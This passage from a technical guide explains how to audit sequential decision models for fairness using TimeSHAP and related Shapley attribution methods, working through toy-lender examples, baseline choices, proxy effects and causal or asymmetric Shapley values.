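| Did the lender stay within tolerance all year? | Periodic fairness, with separate and pooled figures | Dated decisions, a period length and a tolerance |
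| Would this person have received a different decision in another group? | Counterfactual fairness over the full history | The person's history, access to the model and a causal model |
| Does group membership affect the decision by an unjustified route? | Unresolved discrimination, with variables classified at each step | A causal graph, a defended list of resolving variables and access to the model |
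| Do the decisions improve both groups' prospects equally? | Equal expected qualification gain over a stated horizon | Repeated measurements of approved and refused people, and a model of how decisions affect them |

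## Tracing an attribute through a sequence with TimeSHAP

After choosing a fairness definition, the auditor looks for where in a person's history the protected attribute affects the score. TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, does this for recurrent models. It replaces parts of the history with baseline values, runs the model again and records how the score changes. From many such runs it estimates an attribution for the attribute at each time step, and these attributions form the trace.

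### Three ways to explain a recurrent model

Any explanation of a recurrent model has to handle the hidden state. The simplest option is to freeze it, so that the auditor keeps the hidden state from before the latest event and changes only that event's inputs. Bento and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care patients that took this approach.

For the toy lender's group B applicant, with payment measures of 1, 0 and 1, freezing the hidden state understates the contribution of group membership. With the state frozen at its month-two value of 0.8 and a baseline of 0 for the month-three inputs, group membership gets an attribution of 0.20. The other 0.15 of its contribution is already in the frozen state. The error is larger for models with longer memories. If the lender kept 0.9 of the old hidden state each month instead of 0.5, the contribution of group membership would approach 2.0 over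 a long history, but its attribution with a frozen state would still be 0.20.

Another option is to treat the hidden state as one extra feature with its own baseline. With a baseline of 0, the hidden state gets an attribution of 0.40. The auditor can then tell that the past matters, but not that 0.15 of the 0.40 comes from group membership and 0.25 from the payment measure in month one.

TimeSHAP perturbs the whole sequence, and the network recomputes the hidden state each time. TimeSHAP therefore recovers the full 0.35 for group membership, split into 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 over the three months.

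| Approach | Group membership | Payments | Hidden state | Total explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeze the hidden state | 0.20 | 1.00 | – | 1.20 |
| Treat it as one feature | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Perturb the whole sequence | 0.35 | 1.25 | – | 1.60 |

The drawback is computing time, because every altered history has to go through the network again.

### How TimeSHAP works

#### The input and baseline matrices

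TimeSHAP arranges a history as a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event. A baseline matrix $B$ of the same size holds the replacement values. For the group B applicant, with payments in the top row and group membership in the bottom row,

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A vector $z$ of ones and zeros states what to keep and what to replace. TimeSHAP can apply it to rows, to get attributions for features, or to columns, to get attributions for events:

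$$h^{f}(z)=D_zX+(I-D_z)B,\qquad h^{e}(z)=XD_z+B(I-D_z)$$

Here $D_z$ is the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Replacing the group row of the toy history lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.25, and replacing only the column for month two lowers it from 1.6 to 1.5. For single cells, a matrix of ones and zeros marks which entries to keep and which to replace.

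At the feature level, the toy applicant's attributions are 1.25 for payments and 0.35 for group membership. At the event level, they are 0.30, 0.10 and 1.20 for the three months. The event values combine payments with group membership, so the auditor needs cell attributions to see how much group membership contributed in each month.

When the attribute is fixed, cell perturbations create applicants who belong to group B in January, group A in February and group B again in March. The training data probably contains no such histories, so the model's scores for them may be erratic. Feature perturbations avoid this problem because they change the attribute's whole row.

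#### The weighted linear fit

TimeSHAP estimates Shapley values with the method of KernelSHAP, a general-purpose tool that it extends to sequences. It scores many altered histories and fits a linear model to the results:

$$f(h(z))\approx w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_iz_i$$

There are $m$ players, where a player is anything that TimeSHAP switches on or off as a unit, such as a row, a column or a cell. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of player $i$. Each altered history has the weight

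$$\pi(z)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of players kept. With ten players, a history that keeps one player has 70 times the weight of a history that keeps five. The formula is infinite for the complete history and for the complete baseline, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly.

The two-input fraud model used earlier to explain the Shapley value can serve as a check. Matching its two extreme scores gives $w_0=0.10$ and $w_1+w_2=0.70$. The large amount alone added 0.20 and the unfamiliar device alone added 0.10. These two cases have equal weight, so the fit minimises

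$$(w_1-0.20)^2+(w_2-0.10)^2$$

The solution is 0.40 for the amount and 0.30 for the device, which matches the averages over the two orders. With many players, there are too many combinations to score them all, so TimeSHAP samples some of them and its attributions become estimates.

#### Pruning old events

Exact event attributions for a sequence of $l$ events require $2^l$ altered histories. TimeSHAP reduces this number by merging old events that have little combined effect:

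1. Split the history into a recent block, which at first contains only the latest event, and an older block.
2. Compute the Shapley value of the older block, treating the two blocks as the only players.
3. If its absolute value is below a chosen tolerance, merge the older block into one player and stop.
4. Otherwise, move one more event into the recent block and repeat.

With only two players, the Shapley value of the older block is simple:

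$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\left[f(X)-f(X_{\text{recent}})+f(X_{\text{old}})-f(B)\right]$$

Here $X_{\text{recent}}$ keeps the recent block and replaces everything else, and $X_{\text{old}}$ does the opposite. The scores $f(X)$ and $f(B)$ are the same for every split, so each split needs only two new runs of the model. The computation needed for the search therefore grows linearly with the length of the history, and it grows exponentially only with the number of events that remain separate.

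In the toy lender, months one and two together contribute 0.40, and month one alone contributes 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.35, TimeSHAP would keep months two and three separate and merge everything before them into one player. That player would combine the 0.05 that group membership contributed in month one with the contribution of that month's payment.

Pruning can hide an attribute entirely, because it tests the total contribution of old events. Suppose the baseline for the payment measure is 1.2, so the applicant's payment in month one contributes 0.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.05. This cancels the 0.05 from group membership, and TimeSHAP would merge month one at any positive tolerance. An auditor can guard against this by testing the old cells of the protected attribute on their own before accepting a cut-off.

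Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022), in *WindowSHAP*, criticise pruning for assuming that the most important events come at the end of a sequence. They suggest that this assumption may explain why TimeSHAP did worse than their own method on two of three clinical models. The objection is especially relevant to fairness audits of models whose sequences, like those of the medical model Comet, open with tokens for sex, race and age, because those tokens would be the first candidates for merging.

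#### Grouping cells

Even after pruning, attributing every cell separately takes too much computation, since a history with 14 events and 40 features still has 560 cells. TimeSHAP therefore computes the event and feature attributions first and selects the most important events and features. It treats each cell where a selected event and a selected feature meet as a separate player and groups the rest, for example by combining one feature's cells across all the less important events.

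The auditor should include the protected attribute among the selected features even if its feature attribution is small, since otherwise its cells may be grouped with others. A design that takes less computation treats each of the attribute's cells as a player and combines all other inputs into one more player. The toy history would then have four players instead of six. If the model has interactions, this may change the attributions, because they depend on how the auditor defines the players.

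This dependence can be large for an attribute that appears in every event. For example, a model might flag a customer if a payment is late and a group code appears in at least one of twelve months. If the auditor switches the code on or off in all months at once, the code and the late payment each get half the credit. If each month's code is a separate player, the twelve codes together get only 1/13 of the credit, or about 8%. The late payment gets the rest because any one code is enough, and at least one is already present when the payment is added, unless the payment comes first in the order.

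*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms: adding up cell attributions over time does not recover the attribution from switching the whole feature. In the toy lender, both calculations give 0.35, but only because its inputs do not interact. For a real model, the auditor should take the total from the feature-level attribution and use the cell attributions to see how it is distributed over time.

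#### What the auditor needs

Bento and colleagues distribute TimeSHAP as a Python package. The auditor supplies the history to explain, a baseline, and a function that takes a batch of histories and returns the model's scores. TimeSHAP works with any model that can be wrapped in such a function, so the auditor does not need the model's weights. The function can also return the hidden state, which makes the calculation much faster. If a vendor only lets auditors see past decisions, they cannot use TimeSHAP, because it needs the model's scores for thousands of histories that never occurred.

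### Choosing the baseline

The baseline changes the whole trace as well as the total. For the toy lender, the auditor might use 0, which stands for membership of group A, or 0.4, the population average if group B makes up 40% of the population:

| Applicant and baseline | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group B, baseline 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Group A, baseline 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
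| Group B, baseline 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Group A, baseline 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

The difference between the two groups is 0.35 with either baseline. An auditor who reported only that group membership added 0.21 to an applicant's score would understate the difference between that applicant and an otherwise identical member of group A. The 0.21 would also change if the population changed, even if the model did not. Reporting the 0.35 difference avoids both problems in this model.

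In a model with interactions, the difference between attributions can be smaller than the difference between scores. Suppose the score is payments multiplied by group membership, and two applicants both have a payment measure of 1. Their scores are 1 in group B and 0 in group A. With both baselines at 0, group membership has an attribution of 0.5 for the group B applicant and 0 for the other, because half of the interaction's effect is attributed to payments. The difference in scores is therefore worth computing too.

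A baseline of 0.4 also matches no applicant, since everyone in this example is coded 0 or 1, and a network may respond strangely to values in between. The auditor can instead compute the attribution once against each real value and average the results, weighted by population share. For the group B applicant in the toy lender, this gives 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.21, the same as before.

#### Evidence from time-series models

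The baselines of the other inputs matter too. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) trained a classifier on each of 49 time-series datasets and then gave each classifier an all-zero series. If zero represented missing information, the classifiers should have been unsure, but 42 of the 49 assigned one class a probability above 0.95.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim also built an artificial problem with known correct attributions. The model counted the cycles in two waves and compared their total frequency with a threshold. They measured agreement with the correct attributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction and around 0 for unrelated values. An all-zero baseline scored −0.174 and the average training series scored 0.708. A series placed at the model's decision boundary scored 0.911, and using the whole training set scored 0.906 but took about 85 times as long. They recommend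 a baseline with a predicted probability near 0.5, so that the attributions explain why the model reached its decision rather than remaining undecided. The test used 30 artificial series, so the ranking may differ for loan or hospital data.

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, found less reason for concern. Zero and average baselines performed about equally well in most of their tests, and the average was better in some. The two sets of results are compatible because the meaning of zero depends on how the developer scaled the data. If each feature is standardised to a mean of zero, the two baselines are almost the same. An auditor should check the scaling before accepting a software default.

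Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, tested how stable TimeSHAP's attributions are by taking one test example from each of four datasets and changing the background data ten times. Stability varied by dataset, and KernelSHAP was the most sensitive of the methods they compared. Four examples are too few to show how often an audit's result would depend on the background data, but repeating an audit with several reasonable baselines takes little effort compared with defending a result that depends on a single baseline.

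#### Filling missing cells by prediction

Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) point out in *ShaTS* that a fixed baseline can bias attributions if it does not reflect the distribution of the data. *DynSHAP* (2026) proposes an alternative for survival models that update a patient's risk over time. It fills missing cells with values predicted from the remaining cells, because a patient's measurements are likely to be correlated across time.

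This would produce more realistic payment histories, but it is a poor way to trace a fixed attribute. If the auditor removes group membership in month two, the entries for months one and three reveal it, and the prediction restores it. Suppose payments carry no information about group and the prediction is 0.4 when all three entries are missing. The group B applicant's attributions would then be 0.07 in every month, even though the lender gives month three four times the weight of month one. The trace would show what each entry reveals about the applicant instead of how much the model uses it. Proxies make this problem worse, and handling them requires assumptions about causal order.

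### The bank fraud study

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on the bank's account-takeover model, a GRU, with a dataset of about 20 million events. They explained only sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, using 32,000 sampled combinations. Pruning shortened the median sequence from 138.5 events to 14.

The latest event contributed only 41% of the score on average, so an analysis that froze the hidden state would have left most of the score unexplained. Bento and colleagues also report that the model relied on features and events that fraud analysts regard as signs of account takeover, which is some evidence that the attributions are sensible.

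The client's age had an average attribution of 0.090, which was high enough for Bento and colleagues to suspect discrimination. They say a later bias audit confirmed the suspicion by finding higher false positive rates for older clients, meaning that the model wrongly flagged legitimate older clients more often than legitimate younger ones.

In one of the explained sequences, age contributed mostly through events that were otherwise unimportant. A fixed attribute could well behave like this, since the model receives it again with every event, including unimportant ones. In the toy lender, group membership adds 0.10 in month two even though the applicant's payment measure that month is 0. An auditor who examined only the most suspicious transactions in such a sequence would miss most of the effect of age.

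#### Weaknesses of the study

Bento and colleagues report the bias audit in a single sentence and do not give its figures. Without the false positive rates, the age groups or the number of clients, readers cannot tell whether the gap was 2% against 3% or 2% against 20%, or check whether chance might explain it. The study shows that an attribution led the researchers to a gap, but this does not settle what the finding about age can prove.

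Explaining only flagged sequences also limits what the attributions can show. Suppose the toy lender flags scores above 1.5. The group B applicant scores 1.6, but a group A applicant with the same payments scores 1.25 and is left out of the analysis. With a baseline of 0.4, the auditor would see the group B applicant's attribution of 0.21 but miss the group A applicant's −0.14. An average over flagged clients also does not show whether age raised the scores of older clients and lowered those of younger ones. The auditor should explain a random sample that includes people the model did not flag, and compare the attributions across ages.

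The estimates were also unstable. Bento and colleagues repeated the event explanations ten times and calculated the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation across runs divided by the average attribution. It was 1.71 before pruning and 0.98 afterwards. With pruning, an event with an average attribution of 0.05 would typically vary by about 0.05 between runs, so a single run could make it look twice as important as it is or not important at all.

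Fourteen events and one merged block can be combined in 32,768 ways, about as many as the study sampled, so the estimates for a median sequence should be fairly accurate. The remaining variation may come from longer sequences, or from events whose attributions are so close to zero that even small errors are large relative to them. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce a relative standard deviation of 0.98 to about 0.31. An auditor should do this and report the remaining uncertainty, particularly before comparing one month with another.

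### Later Shapley methods for sequences

Most later methods define the players differently. Nayebi and colleagues group neighbouring time steps into windows, separately for each feature. The windows can have a fixed length, slide along the sequence or split repeatedly wherever the attribution is above a threshold. On hospital records with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, merging ten neighbouring hours reduced computing time by 80%. Unlike TimeSHAP's pruning, the splitting version can merge unimportant steps anywhere in the sequence.

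WindowSHAP divides each window's attribution equally among its time steps. For the toy lender, a three-month window over group membership gets the correct total of 0.35, but each month is assigned 0.117 instead of the actual 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Windows are therefore better for measuring the attribute's total effect during a year than for finding when the effect arose. Papadeas and colleagues found that the number of segments usually mattered more than the method for choosing them, and that equal lengths were often best, so a complicated segmentation is rarely worth the trouble.

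Le Nguyen and Ifrim also use a sliding window, but treat everything inside it as one player and everything outside as the other. They use the same two-player formula that TimeSHAP uses for pruning, so the calculation is exact without sampling. Another version joins neighbouring relevant windows into regions, because the sliding window can spread credit onto irrelevant steps nearby. They designed the method for series with one variable. For an audit, the inside player would have to contain only the protected attribute's cells, or the result would mix the attribute's effect with that of everything else in the window.

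#### Groups of features

ShaTS, which Franco de la Peña and colleagues developed to explain alarms in industrial plants, groups cells before it computes any Shapley values. Each group can be a time step, a feature or a set of related features. Many earlier systems computed an attribution for every cell and then added the attributions up by sensor. In the example of the twelve group codes, grouping first gives the code half the credit, while adding up afterwards gives it 8%.

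Kim and Park's method uses the data to group features that depend on each other, then splits each group's history wherever its distribution changes. This reduces the number of players by 96.9% on average compared with treating each cell as a player. With a matched budget of 50 on power-system data, it took 0.47 seconds per example, while TimeSHAP took 2.00. It also did better than TimeSHAP on tests that delete the inputs with the highest attributions, but that kind of evidence needs its own examination.

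Automatic grouping can cause two problems in a fairness audit. If race and postcode are strongly dependent, the method may combine them into one player, and the auditor cannot then separate the attribute from its proxy. If a fixed attribute is in a group by itself, the method has no reason to divide its history because its distribution never changes, so the auditor gets only a total for the whole sequence, not a trace over time. Specifying the groups by hand avoids both problems.

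#### Errors instead of scores

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, treats every cell as a player but uses a different payoff, the negative squared error of a forecast, so it can run only after the outcome is known. A positive attribution means the cell reduced the error, whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

Such attributions are easy to misread. Suppose the group B applicant's true risk was 1.25, so the toy lender's score of 1.6 was too high. With payments and group membership as the two players and baselines of 0, payments get 1.125 and group membership gets 0.315. Group membership appears to help, although removing it would have made the forecast exact. It gets a positive value because the calculation also includes the case without payments, where group membership moves the forecast from 0 to 0.35, closer to the truth. An auditor who wants to know whether an attribute improves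 accuracy should also compare the full model's errors with and without it.

The sampling procedure may be the most useful part of TempShap for an audit. It starts from the complete baseline and restores the cells one at a time in random order, then repeats this in reverse and averages each cell's contributions. For a weather dataset with 24 hourly steps and 14 features, one order takes 337 model runs, while an exact calculation takes $2^{336}$. The estimates are unbiased, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of orders. Zhao and colleagues prove that a single order and its reverse give exact values for linear forecasters under squared error. The procedure works equally well with the score as the payoff, so an auditor could use it in place of TimeSHAP's linear fit.

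#### The order and time of events

An attribution for an old event combines the effects of what happened and when it happened. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by moving events to other positions. In one example, reordering a patient's tests and medications without changing them often changed the prediction from a hospital stay of less than three days to a longer one.

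In the toy lender, a payment measure of 1 contributes 0.25 in month one, 0.50 in month two and 1.00 in month three. OrdShap would report the average, 0.58, as the effect of the measure's value, and the increase of 0.375 per month as the effect of its position. For the group membership cells, it would give every month the same value, about 0.12, and attribute the rise from 0.05 to 0.20 entirely to position. An auditor would then not mistake the rise for a change in the applicant. However, OrdShap requires the model to score reordered histories, some of which make no sense, such as a discharge before an admission.

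TimeSHAP explains one score at the end of a sequence, but many fraud and hospital models produce a score at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP into IT-SHAP, which explains each score using the history up to that point. For the toy lender, the total attribution of group membership would be 0.20 after month one, 0.30 after month two and 0.35 after month three, and would level off at 0.40 if the history continued. An auditor using a per-step fairness definition needs this series because an explanation of the last score does not cover the decisions people receive before it.

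#### Explanations built into the model

All these methods require many runs of the model for every person explained. Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, move this computation into pretraining, so that their transformer produces Shapley-based explanations together with its predictions in a single run. This could make it practical to record an attribution for every decision a bank makes. It does not help an auditor who receives a finished model without this training. The explanations also come from the system being audited, so the auditor should recompute a sample of them by perturbing the inputs.

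## Handling proxies and causal order

A trace can miss an attribute's entire effect if the effect comes through proxies. Suppose the toy lender removes group membership from its inputs, which leaves

$$h_3=0.25x_1+0.5x_2+x_3$$

If late wages raise group B's missed-payment measure by 0.3 each month, members of group B score higher than otherwise identical members of group A by

$$0.3\times(0.25+0.5+1)=0.525$$

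Group membership has an attribution of zero because it is no longer an input. But the gap is larger than the 0.35 that group membership added when the lender used it directly.

To trace this gap, the auditor can add group membership to the data as an extra input that the model ignores. Whether group membership gets any credit depends on how the attribution method fills in absent inputs and the order in which it adds them.

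### Two ways to replace an absent input

Let $x_S$ be the inputs that the method keeps and $X_{\bar S}$ the inputs it treats as absent. It can draw the absent inputs at random from the population, or only from people who match the kept inputs:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

The left-hand formula is independent replacement, and the right-hand one is conditional replacement. TimeSHAP's fixed baseline has the same effect here as independent replacement because it also ignores the information the kept inputs contain about the absent ones.

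Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the three payment measures count as one player. If the method keeps only a group B applicant's group membership, independent replacement gives the population's average score, so the attribution to group membership is zero. Conditional replacement gives group B's average score, which is 0.2625 higher. Adding group membership after the payment measures changes nothing, because they already determine the score. Averaging over the two orders, conditional replacement attributes about 0.13 to group membership for members of group B and −0.13 for members of group A.

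The objection to independent replacement is that it tests the model on impossible people, such as the never-married husband mentioned earlier. In the census data that Frye and colleagues used to train an income classifier, 40% of the random draws for someone who had never married described a husband.

Conditional replacement avoids these combinations but can credit an input that the model never uses. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model $f(x_1,x_2)=\beta x_2$ whose inputs have mean zero. If the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$, conditional replacement gives $x_1$ an attribution of $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$, even though changing $x_1$ alone does not change the output. If an auditor cited such an attribution as proof that a lender uses race, the lender could easily show that the claim was wrong.

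Heskes and colleagues also report an argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum for independent replacement. The argument distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Changing one entered value does not change the others, so independent replacement correctly describes cause and effect inside the algorithm. Heskes and colleagues reply that this leaves out root causes whose effects are mostly indirect. For example, a bike-rental model may use temperature but not season. Independent replacement then gives 13°C the same explanation in autumn, when it is cool for the season, and in winter, when it is warm.

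Both methods are valid, but independent replacement shows whether the model uses the group code, while conditional replacement shows what the group code reveals about the score. A fairness auditor usually needs both. A zero from independent replacement supports the claim that the lender does not use group membership as an input, but not the claim that its scores are unrelated to group membership.

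Conditional replacement also needs a second model to fill in the missing values. Frye and colleagues trained neural networks for this, while Heskes and colleagues assumed the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. Errors in this second model distort the attributions and may be largest for small minority groups, which provide the least data. The auditor should hide some known values and check separately for each group whether the second model fills them in realistically.

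### Asymmetric Shapley values

To drop the symmetry axiom, Frye and colleagues give each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1:

$$\phi^{(w)}(i)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

$P_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of inputs that come before $i$. These asymmetric Shapley values satisfy symmetry only if all orders have equal weight, but they still satisfy the other three axioms. Frye and colleagues use conditional replacement throughout.

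The choice of order decides which input gets credit for the lender's gap. To compare the methods, the auditor can subtract the average attribution in group A from the average in group B. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, describe this measure and credit it to earlier work. For the lender without group membership as an input, the differences are:

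| Method | Group membership | Payments | Total gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent replacement | 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Conditional, both orders equally | 0.2625 | 0.2625 | 0.525 |
| Conditional, group membership first | 0.525 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Conditional, payments first | 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, but an auditor who reports only the attribution for group membership could truthfully give 0, 0.2625 or 0.525. Independent replacement gives the same result as putting payments first, so an auditor who uses it treats payments as an acceptable explanation for the gap, perhaps without intending to.

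*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that independent replacement makes the symmetric and asymmetric values identical. This is true of the toy lender, whose inputs simply add up, but the order still matters when inputs interact. In the earlier fraud example, the large amount gets 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes last.

#### Root causes first

The root-cause ordering gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. The auditor needs only a partial list of causes. For instance, the auditor can state that sex comes before occupation without deciding how education and marital status affect each other.

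Frye and colleagues applied this ordering to their census classifier, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year with about 85% accuracy. They put age, sex, native country and race before eight later characteristics, such as education and occupation, a condition that only one in 495 possible orders satisfies. Sex had a fairly small attribution with ordinary Shapley values but the largest of any input with the root-cause ordering, where it accounted for about three percentage points of accuracy. Its attribution rose because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the classifier also uses.

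This suits an auditor who wants to measure an attribute's total influence, including through proxies. It does not show that the classifier treats two people with the same job and working hours differently because of their sex.

#### Earlier events first

For a history, the auditor can order the steps by time. Each step's attribution is then the information it adds to that from all earlier steps. Frye and colleagues tested this on an LSTM that detected epileptic seizures in electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Each recording lasted one second and had 178 steps, and the network was 98% accurate.

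Ordinary Shapley values were spread across the whole second and varied by less than a factor of ten. Asymmetric values, which respect the time ordering, fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. Frye and colleagues also trained separate networks on progressively longer initial segments of the sequence. The networks' accuracy closely tracked the running total of the asymmetric values, which is good evidence that these values measure what each additional step contributes.

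The first 25 steps of a recording got the credit because they came first, not because they contain special signs of a seizure. Any other stretch of 25 steps would have been about as informative. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Frye and colleagues understood why the credit moved to earlier steps, but not why this made the explanation better. It is better only if the auditor wants to know how early the information became available.

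The time ordering is nearly useless for a fixed attribute. The original toy lender used group membership every month. If payments are unrelated to group and the baseline is the population average, TimeSHAP gives a group B applicant's membership attributions of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10 over the three months. The time ordering with conditional replacement gives 0.175, 0 and 0, because the entry for month one already reveals the other two. The total is the same, but the trace no longer shows how the model weights the months.

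### Putting resolving variables first

Frye and colleagues test for unresolved discrimination, meaning any effect of the protected attribute outside the routes the auditor accepts, by placing the resolving variables before the attribute in the ordering. Any credit the attribute still gets reflects information the resolving variables did not provide.

The method was tested on two invented sets of college admissions data, modelled on the Berkeley case. Each recorded gender, test score and department. In the "fair" data, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the competitive department. In the "unfair" data, it admitted 64% of men and 36% of women, and men also benefited more often from referrals that the data did not record. Admission rates alone would barely distinguish the two colleges.

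Frye and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and used the three orders in which department comes before gender. The value for gender was 0.0002 in the fair data and 0.0105 in the unfair data, each with an uncertainty of 0.0001. The test therefore detected the effect of the referrals even though neither classifier used them as an input.

#### An apparent error in the appendix

The published equations do not match the description of the data. They send 80% of women and 20% of men to department 1, and set the chance of admission in the fair data to

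$$\operatorname{sigmoid}(x_2+2x_3-1)$$

where $x_2$ is the test score, $x_3$ is the department code (0 or 1), and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. This makes department 1 easier to enter, although the text calls it more competitive. The college would then admit about 62% of women and 38% of men, the reverse of the reported figures.

Swapping the department codes in the admission equations gives the reported rates for the fair data. For the unfair data, it gives admission rates of about 66% for men and 34% for women, close to the reported 64% and 36%. The mistake is probably only in the printed equations. It does not undermine the logic of the test, because under either coding, gender affects admission in the fair data only through department. Anyone who repeats the experiment should correct it first.

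#### Accuracy is not a group gap

The 0.0105 is a gain in accuracy, not a difference in admission rates. Frye and colleagues compute attributions for the probability that the model assigns to the correct outcome, then average them. Knowing an applicant's gender as well as the department therefore adds about one percentage point to accuracy, which here means the success rate of predictions drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

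This measure makes small gaps look negligible. Suppose two groups are equal in size and a calibrated model gives them average scores that differ by $d$. If group membership were the model's only information, it would add $d^2/2$ to the model's accuracy. A gap of ten percentage points would therefore add only 0.005.

This measure can miss an unjustified gap completely. Suppose half of each group would repay, but a lender's model gives group A an average score of 0.6 and group B an average of 0.4. Knowing the group does not help the model predict repayment, so group membership gets a value of zero despite the 0.2 gap in scores. An auditor should apply the chosen ordering to the scores themselves and compare the average attributions between groups, as in the table above.

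#### Where the ordering falls short

The census experiment puts sex first, while the admissions experiment puts gender after department. The conference's area chair said the paper by Frye and colleagues left unclear when to follow the causal order and when to reverse it. The purpose of an audit can determine which order to use. Putting the attribute first measures its total influence, while putting it after the resolving variables measures the influence that remains once the auditor has accepted certain routes.

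The published rule requires resolving variables to come before the protected attribute but doesn't restrict where other inputs go. If the toy lender's auditor accepts no resolving variables, the whole 0.525 gap is unresolved, but the rule allows both orders and attributes only 0.2625 of it to group membership. To attribute the whole gap to group membership, the auditor should also put all other inputs after the protected attribute.

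Even with this addition, the test can miss discrimination. If every woman had applied to one department and every man to the other, department would have revealed gender completely. The test would then have given gender a value of zero and attributed the unfair referrals to department. The auditor should check that both groups are well represented at each value of a resolving variable before relying on a small result.

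### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders but change how the method fills in absent inputs. Their causal Shapley values use

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

so the absent inputs take the values they would have if someone had set the kept inputs from outside. Setting a cause changes its effects, but setting an effect leaves its causes alone.

Suppose wages arrive late in certain regions, and more members of group B live there for historical reasons. Group membership and late payments share a cause, but changing a person's group would not change the payments. Conditional replacement would still attribute half of the lender's 0.525 gap to group membership, while the causal values would attribute none of it.

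The lender's scores still differ between groups despite that zero. Pan and colleagues point out that a shared cause can contribute to a disparity even when no causal path leads from the protected attribute to the decision, so counting only causal paths gives an incomplete explanation. Causal values are suited to measuring the effect of group membership itself, but an auditor who needs to explain the whole gap should also include shared causes.

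Causal values have the advantage of separating direct from indirect effects. The direct effect is the change in the score when the method sets one input and leaves the distribution of the others alone. The indirect effect is the further change in the score that occurs because setting that input changes the distribution of the others. Suppose the toy lender uses group membership directly, and group membership also causes the higher payment measure and comes first in the causal order. The total difference between groups is then 0.875, of which 0.35 is direct and 0.525 is indirect.

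Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals on an October day and 6,241 on a December day, both at about 13°C. Independent replacement attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season, and the causal values divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because it seems more natural, but acknowledge that user studies would have to confirm this. For an auditor, stating clearly which effect the number measures matters more than whether the explanation seems natural.

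### Interactions and uncertain causes

When inputs interact, putting one first can reduce its credit, even though this is supposed to favour it. Suppose a lender approves people who pay early in group A and people who pay late in group B, and half of each group pays late. The lender then approves half of each group, so knowing only the group does not help to predict the decision. The root-cause ordering, which puts group membership first, therefore gives it no credit and gives payments all of it, although the lender reverses its rule according to group. Putting payments first gives all the credit to group membership.

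Heskes and colleagues use the same mathematical pattern to show that asymmetric values are sensitive to causal links of zero strength. For an approved applicant, each of the two inputs has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If the auditor adds an arrow from group to payments, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, even if the arrow has no effect on the data. An auditor who isn't sure whether such a link exists could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same records. Heskes and colleagues concede that asymmetric values, combined with their own causal replacement, may be preferable when a clear order in time determines the causal order, as it often does in a history of payments.

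Interactions of this kind also occur in real data. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) predicted violent crime rates in US communities from the share of people aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who had never married. Separately, these inputs explained 7.6% and 9.2% of the variation. Together they explained 22.7%, more than the sum of 16.8%, even though inputs this strongly correlated might be expected to explain less than their sum. Whichever input came second therefore received much more credit than it would have alone.

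Kelen and colleagues suggest using additive models, which sum a separate function of each input and so rule out most such interactions. An additive model of the crime data explained 10.8% of the variation with both inputs, and the input that came second got less credit than it would have alone. Restricting the model this way sometimes makes it much less accurate. On air-quality data from five Chinese cities, an additive model left 83% of the variation unexplained, compared with 63% for an unrestricted model.

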